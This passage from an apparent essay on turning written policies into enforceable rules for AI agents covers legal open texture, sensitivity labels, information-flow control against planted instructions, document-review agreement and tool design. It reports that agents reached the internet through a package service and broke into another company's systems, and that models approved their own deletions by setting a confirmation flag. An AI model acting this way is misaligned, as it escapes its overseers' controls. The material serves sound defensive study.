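Every row applies an exact comparison to the same data. People had seldom needed to choose between them before, because an officer with a speed gun takes a reading, stops the car and writes a ticket. According to Slashdot's discussion of the experiment, a driver who habitually exceeds the limit by 5 miles per hour may break the law dozens of times in an hour of city driving, but is very unlikely to get more than one ticket. Continuous measurement exposed a gap in the meaning of "a speeding offence", much as reproductive technology had exposed one in the meaning of "mother".

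The experiment is weaker evidence for open texture than the variation in tickets might suggest. People can agree that 57 is more than 55 and still disagree about how much tolerance to allow, because that depends on how strictly to enforce the law. A legislature could also settle the counting in one sentence, for example by making any continuous period above the limit one offence. Different programs should then reach the same count from the same readings. Numerical terms can therefore be closed if somebody specifies the unit, the tolerance and the counting method as well as the number.

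The refund rule from the first section, which caps the amount in each request, fails this condition. If the agent divides a $900 refund into two $450 requests, the monitor allows both. The English requirement did not specify whether two payments for the same complaint count as one refund.

Even when a term can be closed completely, people may not want it closed. Shay and her co-authors asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she said yes only if she could build in an exception for herself. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that some inefficiency and indeterminacy are worth preserving, partly because inefficiency protects people against perfect enforcement of the law. Their argument is about whether to close a term, which presupposes that it can be closed.

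### How much of a legal text is open?

Some researchers have tried to measure open texture before anyone writes code. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues (2024) asked 26 annotators to identify open-textured words in legal text. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which the researchers consider high. When annotators agreed that a word was open, they also tended to agree on how open it was. Four annotators were enough to flag much the same clauses as a group with twenty more.

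This is encouraging for an operator, who could have four people read a policy and list the words that need attention before anyone encodes it. But the four might still disagree about how to apply those words. Two readers can both mark "reasonable" as open because each expects the other to disagree about what is reasonable. Annotators can mark only the openness they notice, and a reader from the days of the speed gun might well have passed over "a speeding offence". The method is better suited to finding Hart's foreseeable penumbra than the unforeseen cases that interested Waismann.

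Surden (2011), in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, argues that legal outcomes are harder to predict when officials have more choices about which laws apply, how to interpret them and whether to make an exception. Constitutional disputes leave many such choices. In one comparison that Surden cites, experts predicted the US Supreme Court's decisions correctly only 59% of the time. Personal income tax leaves far fewer choices, and the US tax authority routinely accepts the results of tax software.

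On this account, tax law is predictable only partly because its wording is clear. Officials could routinely dispute a taxpayer's reliance on the published rules, but by convention they don't. So a term may be closed in practice because an institution has stopped arguing about it, and would reopen if the institution started again. *Closing the Loop* presents the philosopher John Horty's account of how courts can close cases more formally. If a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, and that this reason outweighs its recreational use, later courts must treat an equally dangerous motor scooter the same way. But the ruling doesn't settle whether an ambulance is a vehicle, because the court never weighed emergency function as a reason.

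Tax software also benefits from inputs that arrive as amounts, dates and reference codes, usually each supported by a document. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes its success to these inputs and to the fact that most of the reasoning is arithmetic. When the results are illegal, it is usually because someone has manipulated how real events are translated into accounting categories. The program can add up business expenses without error, but a person has to decide whether dinner with an old friend who is also a client counts as one.

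### When the record is the fact

The dinner took place whether or not anyone entered it in the accounts, so the entry can misdescribe it. Other facts exist because a record or a formal act creates them, and these give defenders of formalization their best argument. If the record creates the fact, a classifier has nothing beyond the record to interpret, and formalization has no judgment to relocate.

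Wiles, following the philosopher John Searle, separates rules that direct behaviour from constitutive rules, which create the statuses that other rules use. In one of his examples, signing a contract makes somebody an employee, and employees have access to the office. The second rule can be applied without a theory of employment, by checking whether the first rule has conferred the status.

The nationality program contains a real example. One clause of the Act allows the Secretary of State, if he "thinks fit" in the special circumstances of a case, to treat a period of twelve months as if it were six years. "Special circumstances" is as vague as "good character", but Sergot and colleagues represented the clause without difficulty. They wrote a second rule that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided that it should, which is a yes-or-no fact. He still has to exercise judgment, but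 the Act had already given him that task, so the program did not transfer it to anyone.

Sergot and colleagues also suggested that an airline might encode its rules for refunding tickets. Suppose an airline refunds tickets that passengers have not flown. Its booking system changes a ticket's status to "flown" when the aircraft departs with the passenger on board, and the agent's refund tool reads that status. A defender of formalization can say that, under this policy, "flown" simply means that the status field is set to "flown".

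A flight from London to Edinburgh cannot land because of fog and returns to London. A passenger abandons her trip and asks the agent for a refund. The reference monitor blocks the payment because her ticket's status is "flown", although the flight she took only brought her back to London.

If the airline stands by the record, the monitor has applied the policy correctly, and the passenger's complaint is that the policy is unfair. A member of staff could instead change the status back, arguing that the airline sold her a journey to Edinburgh and did not provide it. The airline would then be treating the status field as evidence of whether she flew her ticket, and would have to decide whether landing in Glasgow and completing the journey by coach counts as flying it.

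The difference between these responses suggests a test of whether a record fully constitutes a fact. It does not if the institution lets people correct the record by pointing to facts outside it. The airline may combine the two responses by making the field final for the agent while its complaints department accepts corrections. "Flown" is then closed for the agent because the complaints department handles the cases in which it is open.

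The abandoned newborns show that a status created by statute can also fail the test. The Act confers citizenship on such a child when nobody can show that the parents did not qualify, so the child's status depends on missing information that may turn up years later. Sergot and colleagues point out that if the parents were found, and neither had been a citizen or settled in the country when the child was born, the conclusion that the child was a citizen would have to be withdrawn. They add that the Act made no provision for this, apparently because its drafters had not thought of it.

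Matching account numbers seems safer. If the same airline lets customers cancel only their own bookings, the monitor can compare the account that made the booking with the account now logged in. This comparison is completely closed, because any two account numbers, now or in the future, are either identical or not.

Suppose a married couple share an account. The wife books a holiday with her sister, and the husband asks the agent to cancel it. The account numbers match, so the monitor allows the cancellation. The comparison is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the booking was the husband's "own". The airline could settle that by declaring in its terms that whoever is logged in counts as the customer. This would make cancellations predictable, but it would also allow a former husband who still knew the password to cancel his ex-wife's holiday without breaking the rule.

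The argument from records therefore shows that formalization can close some terms. It also counts against the conservation claim, because no employee has to compare two account numbers once a program does it. But operators usually compare account numbers to find out whether the right person is making the request, and the comparison settles that only while each account has one user.

### Which terms close, and at what price

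Terms that refer only to a system's own symbols and calculations can be closed completely. Examples are whether two identifiers match, whether a recorded amount is below 500, and whether a deadline calculated from recorded dates has passed. Closing them loses little of the policy's meaning if the policy is about the symbols themselves, as with a rule against executing the same request number twice. When a symbol stands for something else, as an account number stands for a customer, the operator has to accept errors wherever the two don't correspond.

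Terms that depend on somebody's formal decision, such as "approved by the finance director", can close for the program as soon as the system records the decision. The director may have had to think hard and may have decided badly, but the monitor doesn't have to reopen the question. The operator loses the chance to catch a bad approval at the point of enforcement. If the company allows appeals, it also needs a way to update the record before the agent acts on an overturned decision.

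Terms that describe events outside the system, such as "flown", can usually be closed only partly. The record will settle most cases correctly, and an operator can make it final for the rest by accepting some wrong refusals and wrong permissions. A reasonable way to estimate the harm from these errors is to count how often staff now correct the field and ask what would have happened if they could not. The harm can be very great when a program repeats one mistake across a population. Legal errors in Australia's "robodebt" system, which used automated data-matching to raise welfare debts, led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. A class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

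None of the projects closed terms such as "good character" or "sufficient acknowledgment". The British program attached them to its answers as conditions, and the Australian coders marked them for a person to interpret. An operator who wants an automatic answer can substitute a test that can be checked against records, such as treating anyone without a criminal conviction as being of good character. A program could easily apply that rule, but it would refuse someone with a forty-year-old conviction for shoplifting and accept a swindler who had not yet been caught.

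## Who labels the data, and how far do labelers agree?

Norwood's Cedar rule protects a confidential file only if the file has the right label. Files are labeled in several ways, some of which don't involve anyone reading the file.

### How a file gets its label

Microsoft's Purview product attaches sensitivity labels to files, emails and meetings. According to ShareGate's *What are Microsoft Purview sensitivity labels*, the label travels with the content and can encrypt it, restrict sharing, or control what Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, may show.

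In the simplest case, the author of a document picks its label from a list. Mat-Su Borough's *Microsoft Purview Sensitivity Labels*, a staff guide from a local government in Alaska, describes "General" as the label for internal documents such as memos and project updates, and "Confidential" as the one for contracts, negotiations and financial data. Most documents probably fit one description easily, but a memo about a negotiation fits both, so its author has to choose. Emails are labelled "General" by default, so they can carry a label that their author never considered.

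Administrators can label files in bulk. Microsoft (2025) announced a setting that lets the owner of a document library choose one label, which the software applies to every unprotected Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF file there. The owner judges the library as a whole, so if Norwood's finance library is labeled "Confidential", a lunch rota stored in it gets the same label.

Purview can also apply labels when it detects a pattern such as a credit card number. This suits information with a fixed form, but a customer's email about her divorce may contain no pattern to detect. People are also bad at predicting which words relevant documents will contain. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) recounts a 1985 study by Blair and Maron of lawyers who searched about 40,000 documents after a San Francisco train failed to stop at the end of the line.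 The lawyers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but had found about 20%. One reason was that the railway's side wrote of "the unfortunate incident", while the victims' side called it an accident or a disaster. A trained classifier learns from examples instead of a list of words, but people have to label the examples.

The remaining way to label a document is inheritance, which matters most for agents because they produce new documents from old ones. In an example from Microsoft, someone asks Copilot to draft a proposal from a financial analysis marked "Highly Confidential" and a competitive brief marked "Confidential". The proposal becomes "Highly Confidential" because Copilot applies the label with the highest priority. An inherited label replaces any lower-priority label already on the document, even one a person chose. For agents that companies build themselves,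 Microsoft warns that without a stated policy on inheritance, each development team will decide for itself which label takes precedence, with inconsistent results.

Data does not always inherit labels. According to Microsoft, messages in a Teams channel do not inherit the label on their workspace. The label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the date, time or recipients, so Copilot answers "What meetings do I have on Monday?" with unlabelled data. The recipients' names may be the most confidential part of the invitation, for example if the meeting is with an insolvency lawyer.

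In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems such as the international list of causes of death. They argued that when a classification becomes routine, people stop noticing the decisions built into it. Sensitivity labels can hide decisions in the same way. A lawyer may have read a file labeled "General" and cleared it, or the file's author may have left the default label in place. Purview distinguishes labels that people chose from those applied by default, but Copilot's inheritance rule compares only the labels' priority.

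### Label, propagate, check, declassify

A label on a stored file is not enough to control an agent, because the agent may summarize the file and send the summary. Information-flow control, a computer security technique, extends labels to whatever a program derives from labeled data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) used it to build FIDES, a planner described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The planner is the part of an agent that queries the model for the next step and passes on the model's tool calls.

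FIDES starts by giving each incoming item an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", because outsiders can plant instructions in text they control. It also gives each item a confidentiality label, which can be a set of people allowed to read it. For emails, Costa and colleagues infer this set from the sender's and recipients' addresses, so nobody has to write it by hand. They acknowledge that the email may have been shared more widely.

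The system then propagates the labels. If the agent derives a text z from sources x and y, only people who may read both sources may read z:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are allowed to read a customer's complaint, and Ben, Chloe and Dev are allowed to read a price list. If the agent uses both to write a reply, only Ben and Chloe are allowed to read it. Integrity works similarly, since a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

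Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe one policy that allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Another allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is in that information's set of readers. Under the second policy, the agent could send its reply to Ben but not to Dev.

Some legitimate tasks would fail these checks, so the system must allow exceptions. One kind is declassification, which Norwood needed for its anonymized table. Another is endorsement, which accepts untrusted data for a particular purpose. FIDES can base both on the form of an answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner asks a second, isolated model, which has no tools, whether there is a request, and that model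 may answer only yes or no. A policy can let the planner act on the answer because one bit is unlikely to carry a planted instruction.

Costa and colleagues add that short answers are less useful for leaking information. That is true of most documents, but a yes or no can reveal the whole secret if the question is whether Norwood has agreed to a takeover, so somebody still has to decide which yes-or-no answers an outsider may have.

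FIDES also leaves a small leak by design. It restricts direct flows of data, but someone who can watch the agent's tool calls may infer a little from their order. Costa and colleagues thought closing this leak would make agents too restricted to be practical.

### Why the output carries every label

In an ordinary program, engineers can often trace which variables went into a result. A language model processes everything in its context together, and nobody can yet reliably tell which sources shaped a particular sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that for now the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. This leads to "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

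Norwood's agent could reach that point after reading three files. Suppose it has read the complaint and the price list and now opens a staffing plan that only Ana and Dev may read. No one may read all three files, so the rule blocks every message the agent writes from that context, whatever it contains, even the office's opening hours.

Costa and colleagues measured how much their checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo, the benchmark mentioned earlier, which simulates four kinds of work. They compared FIDES with a basic planner that puts every tool result straight into the model's context. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed when there was no attack, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

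| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as real, but they also stopped much of the basic planner's ordinary work. Most of the blocked tasks that the paper describes failed because of "untrusted" labels. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file makes the whole context untrusted. A stronger model would not help the basic planner with a tool call that the policy forbids. The results show that spreading labels can block useful work, but they don't show how often confidentiality labels would do so.

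FIDES loses less because it hides data from the planner. When a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then forward three emails without reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL, another agent system, uses the same pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context. This works best when the agent can choose its next step without seeing the data. It also depends on how well the model uses variables. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger reasoning model, and 41% with GPT-4o.

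Researchers may eventually be able to spread labels more selectively. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information an output carries about each source, or removing a source to see whether the agent's actions change. Either method would show how much a source influenced the agent, and somebody would have to choose how much influence is enough to pass on the source's label.

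The benchmark's data had no labels, so Costa and colleagues had to supply them. For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but an operator has no list of future attacks and has to judge which sources to trust.

### How often do reviewers agree?

Lawyers have studied labelling on a large scale for practical reasons. In American litigation, each side must hand over documents that are "responsive" to the other side's requests, and teams of reviewers may read millions of files to find them. Roitblat and colleagues obtained the results of one review in which 225 lawyers worked for about four months, at about $8.50 per document, to answer a Justice Department request about Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reread the same random sample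 of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions.

Team A agreed with the original review on 75.6% of the documents, and Team B on 72.0%. They agreed with each other on 70.3%. Because most of the documents were irrelevant, the teams would have agreed on about 61% even if both had marked documents at random, each at its own actual rate. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.238, far below the 0.84 that annotators reached on the types of policy rules. Of the 2,067 documents that at least one team marked as responsive, both teams marked only 580.

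Some of the disagreement could be a difference in caution. The original reviewers marked 9.8% of the sample and Team B marked 28.8%, perhaps because Team B was more worried about missing something. But if caution were the only difference, Team B should have marked nearly all of the 488 documents that the original reviewers had marked, and it marked only 263 of them.

A senior Verizon litigator then ruled on the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed. He sided with Team A on 796 and Team B on 691, so neither team was clearly better at judging what he wanted.

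Roitblat and colleagues distinguish two sources of disagreement. Reviewers make random mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they may also read the request differently or have different goals. The senior lawyers who supervised a similar exercise wrote that the proper breadth of "responsive" can depend on who is asking and how risky disclosure would be. Only the second kind of disagreement could be open texture, and the agreement rates do not separate it from random mistakes.

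### Error or real doubt?

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, disputed some commentators' conclusion from such figures that there is no correct answer for a review to find. They showed eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked which were taller than they were wide. Every T had a definite answer, since its height and width differed by more than 5%. Yet the participants chose nine different combinations of Ts, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Many pairs of participants agreed about as often as review teams do. In a comparison by Barnett and Godjevac, two consultants at the software company Autonomy, agreement between pairs of reviews ranged from 66% to 85%.

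The game showed that people can disagree widely about a question that has an answer. To find out whether the same was true of document review, Grossman and Cormack used a 2009 exercise run by the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, which compares search methods. Law students and contract lawyers had labelled 49,285 documents for seven invented requests. Participating teams could appeal against any label, and a senior lawyer for each request made the final decision. The teams appealed 2,976 labels and won 89% of the appeals.

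Grossman and Cormack examined a sample of the overturned labels, up to 50 of each type for each request. They sorted each document into "responsive", "non-responsive" or "arguable", where "arguable" meant that informed, reasonable people might disagree. They found only about 5% of the documents arguable, though they had expected most to be. They thought the senior lawyer was plainly right about nearly 90% and plainly wrong about another 5% or so.

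In one of Grossman and Cormack's examples, a request asked for documents about the destruction or deletion of evidence. An email that used "rip it to shreds" as a figure of speech plainly fell outside the request. Another email discussed deleting redundant copies of some credit approval lists, and they could not say whether deleting a spare copy counted as destruction. This second email falls in Hart's penumbra because more careful reading would not settle whether the request covers it.

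The 5% figure is good evidence that tired or careless reviewers cause much of the disagreement, but it probably understates the real doubt. Teams had little reason to appeal a label if they thought they might lose, so doubtful documents may have stayed out of the sample. Grossman and Cormack also left out the appeals that failed. They argue that the selection had the opposite effect, because each stage picked out controversial documents, and they invited other researchers to check their judgments.

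The senior lawyers were not always consistent either. Grossman was the senior lawyer for the request about destroying evidence, and Cormack reviewed her decisions. He thought nine of them were arguable and one was wrong. When she judged those ten documents again without seeing the earlier labels, she repeated five of her decisions, reversed three and called the other two documents arguable. These were the hardest cases, so the results are weak evidence of her accuracy on ordinary ones. But they suggest that an expert's ruling on an arguable document depends partly on when she makes it.

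The written guidelines may matter more than any of this. TREC's reviewers had detailed instructions for each request. For a request about football and gambling, the guidelines excluded documents about other sports, as well as jokes about football unless they mentioned a specific player, team or game. Whoever wrote the guidelines had already decided many of the doubtful cases, so the study measured only the doubt that remained, which varied by request. Of the documents that the senior lawyer added to a request about "prepay transactions", 20% were arguable, compared with none for a request about energy schedules and bids.

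Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, cite further support for attributing disagreement to error. An earlier researcher had suggested that no search method could do much better than 65% on completeness and accuracy, because people agree with one another only to that extent. Studies have since reported considerably better results from methods that learn from reviewers' feedback. This would be surprising if most disagreements were over questions with no right answer, although a program could also score well by learning one reviewer's interpretation.

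The dispute matters to an operator because mistakes and real doubt have different remedies. A second reading will catch many mistakes, but if two careful readers disagree about a spare copy, someone with authority has to decide. The studies concern "responsive" rather than "confidential", and an organization without guidelines should expect more real doubt than TREC's reviewers had. If the proportions are at all similar, though, most wrong labels in a well-run system will be ordinary mistakes, which makes it harder to blame open texture for most failures of formal rules.

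### What a faultless rule does with ordinary labels

Even fairly accurate labelling can make a perfect rule perform badly. Suppose Norwood has 10,000 files, of which 200 are confidential. Its labelling catches 90% of the confidential files and wrongly marks 3% of the others as confidential.

| | Marked confidential | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not confidential | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
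| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

A reference monitor that blocks every marked file will make no mistakes of its own, but it will still leave 20 confidential files exposed and block 294 harmless ones. Most of the files it blocks (62%) are harmless because harmless files outnumber confidential ones 49 to 1. Staff who find that most refusals are wrong may start approving exceptions without looking, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

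Norwood could make its labelling less cautious. If that cut the wrong marks to 1% but caught only 80% of the confidential files, the rule would wrongly block 98 files and leave 40 exposed. Somebody has to decide whether wrongly blocking 196 fewer files is worth exposing 20 more, and that decision doesn't appear in the rule.

Information-flow control magnifies the effect of labeling errors. An agent that reads 20 files at random has about a 33% chance of opening one that is actually confidential, but a 62% chance of opening one marked confidential. If the agent's output inherits every label, one marked file is enough for the monitor to block anything the agent then writes from that context for an outside recipient.

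The example assumes that each file either is or isn't confidential. If the 5% figure from the TREC study applied to Norwood's 314 wrong labels, about 16 of them would be on files that informed people could label either way. Better labelling could in principle correct the other 298.

### When the right label depends on the recipient

Some files have no single correct label because the same information may be acceptable to share in one setting and harmful in another. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, built her theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, on this point. She argues that people judge the sharing of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. Those norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist,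 but not to her employer.

Norwood's agent would face the same problem with a customer's home address. A courier needs the address to deliver her order, but a company that sells mailing lists should not get it. A rule that checks only for a "confidential" label will either block the courier or let the company have the address.

The sets of readers in FIDES partly solve this, because Norwood can include the courier and exclude the mailing-list company. But they do not record the purpose, so the set is the same whether the courier uses the address to deliver a parcel or to advertise its own services. Norwood could add a field for the purpose of each request, but the agent or its user would have to fill it in, and the monitor could not verify the stated purpose from the file.

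Information can also become sensitive when the agent combines it. Suppose every employee may read Norwood's holiday calendar and its list of people with keys to the warehouse. An agent that combines them can work out which nights nobody with a key will be nearby. Because every employee may read both sources, the propagation rule lets every employee read the result. Norwood could write a special rule for that pair of files, but only after somebody had noticed what the combination reveals.

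## What does the design of the tools decide before any rule is checked?

A reference monitor checks tool calls, so it can apply a rule about an action only if the action appears as its own call or as a value inside one. An agent that works with a hospital's records might have a single tool that sends any web request, or separate tools for looking up a patient and recording a measurement. The hospital's engineers could enforce much more of the same written policy with the separate tools.

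### Broad and narrow tools

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to read patients' records and enter routine measurements, but never to change a prescription. The clinic's developer could give the agent a shell, which runs whatever command it receives as text. She could instead provide a tool for raw web requests, which takes a method (GET to fetch data, POST to send it), an address and a body. Or she could write a narrow tool for each job:

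```
look_up_patient(patient_id)
record_observation(patient_id, kind, value, unit)
```

The table shows what a rule can tell apart without another program to interpret the call.

| Tool | What a rule can tell apart | Who drew the distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | One piece of text from another, including the program name at the start of a command | The people who wrote and named the programs on the machine |
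| Raw web request | Fetching from sending, and one address from another | The people who designed the web's methods and the record system's addresses |
| `look_up_patient` | One patient from another | The developer, who made the patient a separate argument |
| `record_observation` | Blood pressure from weight, and 80 from 800 | The developer, who chose the arguments and the list of kinds |

The narrow tools need no rule to enforce the ban on changing prescriptions, because neither tool can change one. With raw requests, a simple rule can enforce the ban only if the record system receives prescriptions at their own address. If it accepts every kind of entry at the same address, only the body of the request distinguishes a prescription from a blood pressure reading.

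A monitor could read the body, but somebody would have to write a program that finds the patient, the kind of entry and the value in it, which is most of the work of writing the narrow tools. The clinic can put this work into the tools or into the monitor, but it can't avoid it. Shells are harder to monitor this way, because a short command can start a script that runs many other commands, and the text that the monitor checks may not mention any of them.

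Narrow tools also leave one classification to the model, which chooses the tool to call. Suppose the developer adds `add_note(patient_id, text)`, which looks narrow but accepts any text, and a patient tells the agent that her doctor wants her to double her tablets. If the agent writes the new dose in a note and a nurse acts on it, the agent has in effect changed a prescription through a call that the clinic permits.

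### The policy and the call

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the underlying difficulty a "semantic gap", meaning that people state a policy at one level of abstraction and software enforces it at another. Conventional computers deal with this by having layers, so engineers can place each restriction in the layer that has the concepts it needs. An operating system's kernel can control which files a browser may write to, but it has no information about what a cookie is for. The browser does, so it controls which cookies go to which websites.

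Agents lack such layers. A model turns "tidy up this patient's record" directly into tool calls, with no software in between that works with concepts such as "prescription" or "duplicate entry". An agent may also have a shell, a browser and direct connections to several services, so it can often do the same thing in several ways. A policy on prescriptions has to cover all of these ways, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. According to the paper, agents also combine tools as they work and can visit any address, so rule writers have no fixed list of actions to write rules about.

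A tool called `order_medication` would supply part of the missing layer, because it turns a policy concept into something a monitor can check. But whoever classifies tools and commands may misjudge what they can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but exempted one that could also send data out. This was a factual mistake rather than a case of open texture, because nobody who knew what the command could do would have needed to debate the meaning of "send".

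The people who provide a service may also underestimate what it can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections but given them a service that its operators saw as a way to fetch software packages, and the agents used it to reach the internet more widely.

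### Raw requests against typed tools

An experiment in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much narrower tools achieve by themselves. It used MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks in which an agent works with electronic medical records, for example by checking a patient's data or ordering medication. In one condition, the agent had generic GET and POST tools and composed its own web requests. In another, it had eight typed tools, one for each endpoint (a kind of request the record system accepts). Both conditions used GPT-5 with the same written policy in its prompt, and neither had a monitor to block forbidden calls.

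Hong and colleagues also wrote a program that uses a language model to generate adversarial tasks, in which a simulated user tries to make the agent break the policy. They ran 50 of these tasks.

| | Raw requests | Eight typed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, unsafe runs | 39.0% | 23.0% |
| Ordinary tasks, runs with unknown safety | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary tasks, completed successfully | 64% | 59% |
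| Adversarial tasks, unsafe runs | 78.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial tasks, runs with unknown safety | 4.0% | 4.0% |

A run counted as unsafe if it broke at least one of 23 requirements that a program could check. Some checks needed information that the agent's call did not contain. In those cases, the researchers returned the agent to the moment before the call and asked it to repeat the call with the missing information. They counted the run as unsafe if the agent could not supply the information, and as "unknown" if it repeatedly made a different call.

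On ordinary tasks, typed tools would still have reduced unsafe runs by more than 15 percentage points even if every unknown run with raw requests was safe and every unknown run with typed tools was unsafe. The adversarial result is weaker, because the 16-point difference amounts to only eight of the 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues do not report a significance test for either comparison. Language models drafted the policy, so a hospital's own rules might give different figures.

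With raw requests, the model had to choose the method, address and body layout every time. The typed tools, or wrappers, fixed those choices in advance for each endpoint, so the model only had to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. The wrappers did not decide which patients the agent could discuss with whom, or which orders were appropriate. Hong and colleagues don't explain why unsafe runs became rarer. Perhaps a list of named arguments prompts the model to establish facts, such as the patient's identity, that it might otherwise have assumed.

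Some rules can't be written until the tools are changed. In an airline benchmark that Hong and colleagues also used, the tool for cancelling a ticket took only the ticket's number. To check that the ticket belonged to the customer asking, they added an argument for the customer's ID and compared it with the ticket's owner. They had to add arguments to 6 of the airline's 16 tools and 6 of the 8 medical ones in all. The agent fills in this customer ID itself, so unlike the earlier comparison with the logged-in account, the check does not show that the agent is talking to the ticket's owner.

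### What a tool's author declares

Many agents learn what their tools do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. In the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, a tool's definition includes a name, a description for people and models to read, and a schema that gives the type of each argument (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The tool's author may add annotations about its behaviour.

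How much a rule can control depends on the arguments a tool takes. In one of the specification's examples, a tool called `execute_sql` runs a database query and takes two pieces of text, `region` and `query`. A rule can easily require the region to be "us-west1", but the query is much harder to control because it may read one row or delete a table. A rule that blocked every query containing the word "delete" would also stop a harmless search for customers who had asked the company to delete their accounts. The tool is also designed so that the region appears in the header of the web request, where network equipment can act on it without reading the query.

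A tool's schema can be valid without revealing much about the tool's effects. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, from those in the official registry that run locally and use a common packaging system. The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools. None of the tools had a serious schema error, but 58.8% had no annotations. Every server that offered tools had annotated either all of them or none.

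The reference pages of the Model Context Protocol define four annotations about behaviour, each true or false:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool does not modify its environment.
- `destructiveHint` means that it may perform destructive updates, as opposed to "only additive updates".
- `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect.
- `openWorldHint` means that the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does.

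Even `readOnlyHint` can be interpreted in more than one way. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, specifies that read-only tools do not create, update or delete data in any system. If the clinic's record system logs the name of everyone who opens a file, `look_up_patient` creates data whenever the agent uses it. Most developers would probably still call it read-only, because they don't think of the log as part of what the tool does.

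When an author leaves out an annotation, the program that connects the agent to the tool should assume the worst, including that the tool is destructive. The specification also requires that program to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is sensible, since a dishonest author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, but somebody has to decide which servers to trust. A post on the official Model Context Protocol blog (2026) says that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how anyone could use a flag they could not trust. The post advises using annotations for decisions such as when to show a warning, and relying on network controls or isolation when a guarantee is necessary.

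An honest author can still give the wrong answer for a particular operator. The same post notes that "external" may mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. Norwood's managers had to decide whether a contractor was "outside the company", but the author of a tool that Norwood downloads probably doesn't know about the contractor or Norwood.

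Some tool designers require confirmation as an argument, so the tool runs only if the call contains `confirm=true`. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Neither Side Confirms* with a harmless request to delete an old note. In opencode, a coding agent, and four kits for building agents, the model set the value to true itself and the tool deleted the note. The argument had the right type, but it did not record anybody's approval.

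### Three tests of "destructive"

Whether a tool is destructive matters more as agents increasingly change things instead of only looking them up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that directly modify outside environments rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

Definitions of a "destructive" tool differ. MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says MCP's annotation means that a tool performs irreversible actions. Yao and colleagues count a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

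| Action | MCP: not only additive | *Hitchhiker's Guide*: irreversible | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a patient's record, so that it leaves the active list | Probably destructive, because the tool changes an existing record | Not destructive, because staff can restore the record | Not destructive, for the same reason |
| Overwrite a file after saving a backup | Destructive to the file, although the backup preserves its contents | Not destructive while the backup exists | Not destructive while the backup exists |
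| Send an email | Arguably not destructive, because it adds a message and removes nothing | Destructive, because the sender cannot rely on recalling it | Destructive, because the definition includes sending messages |

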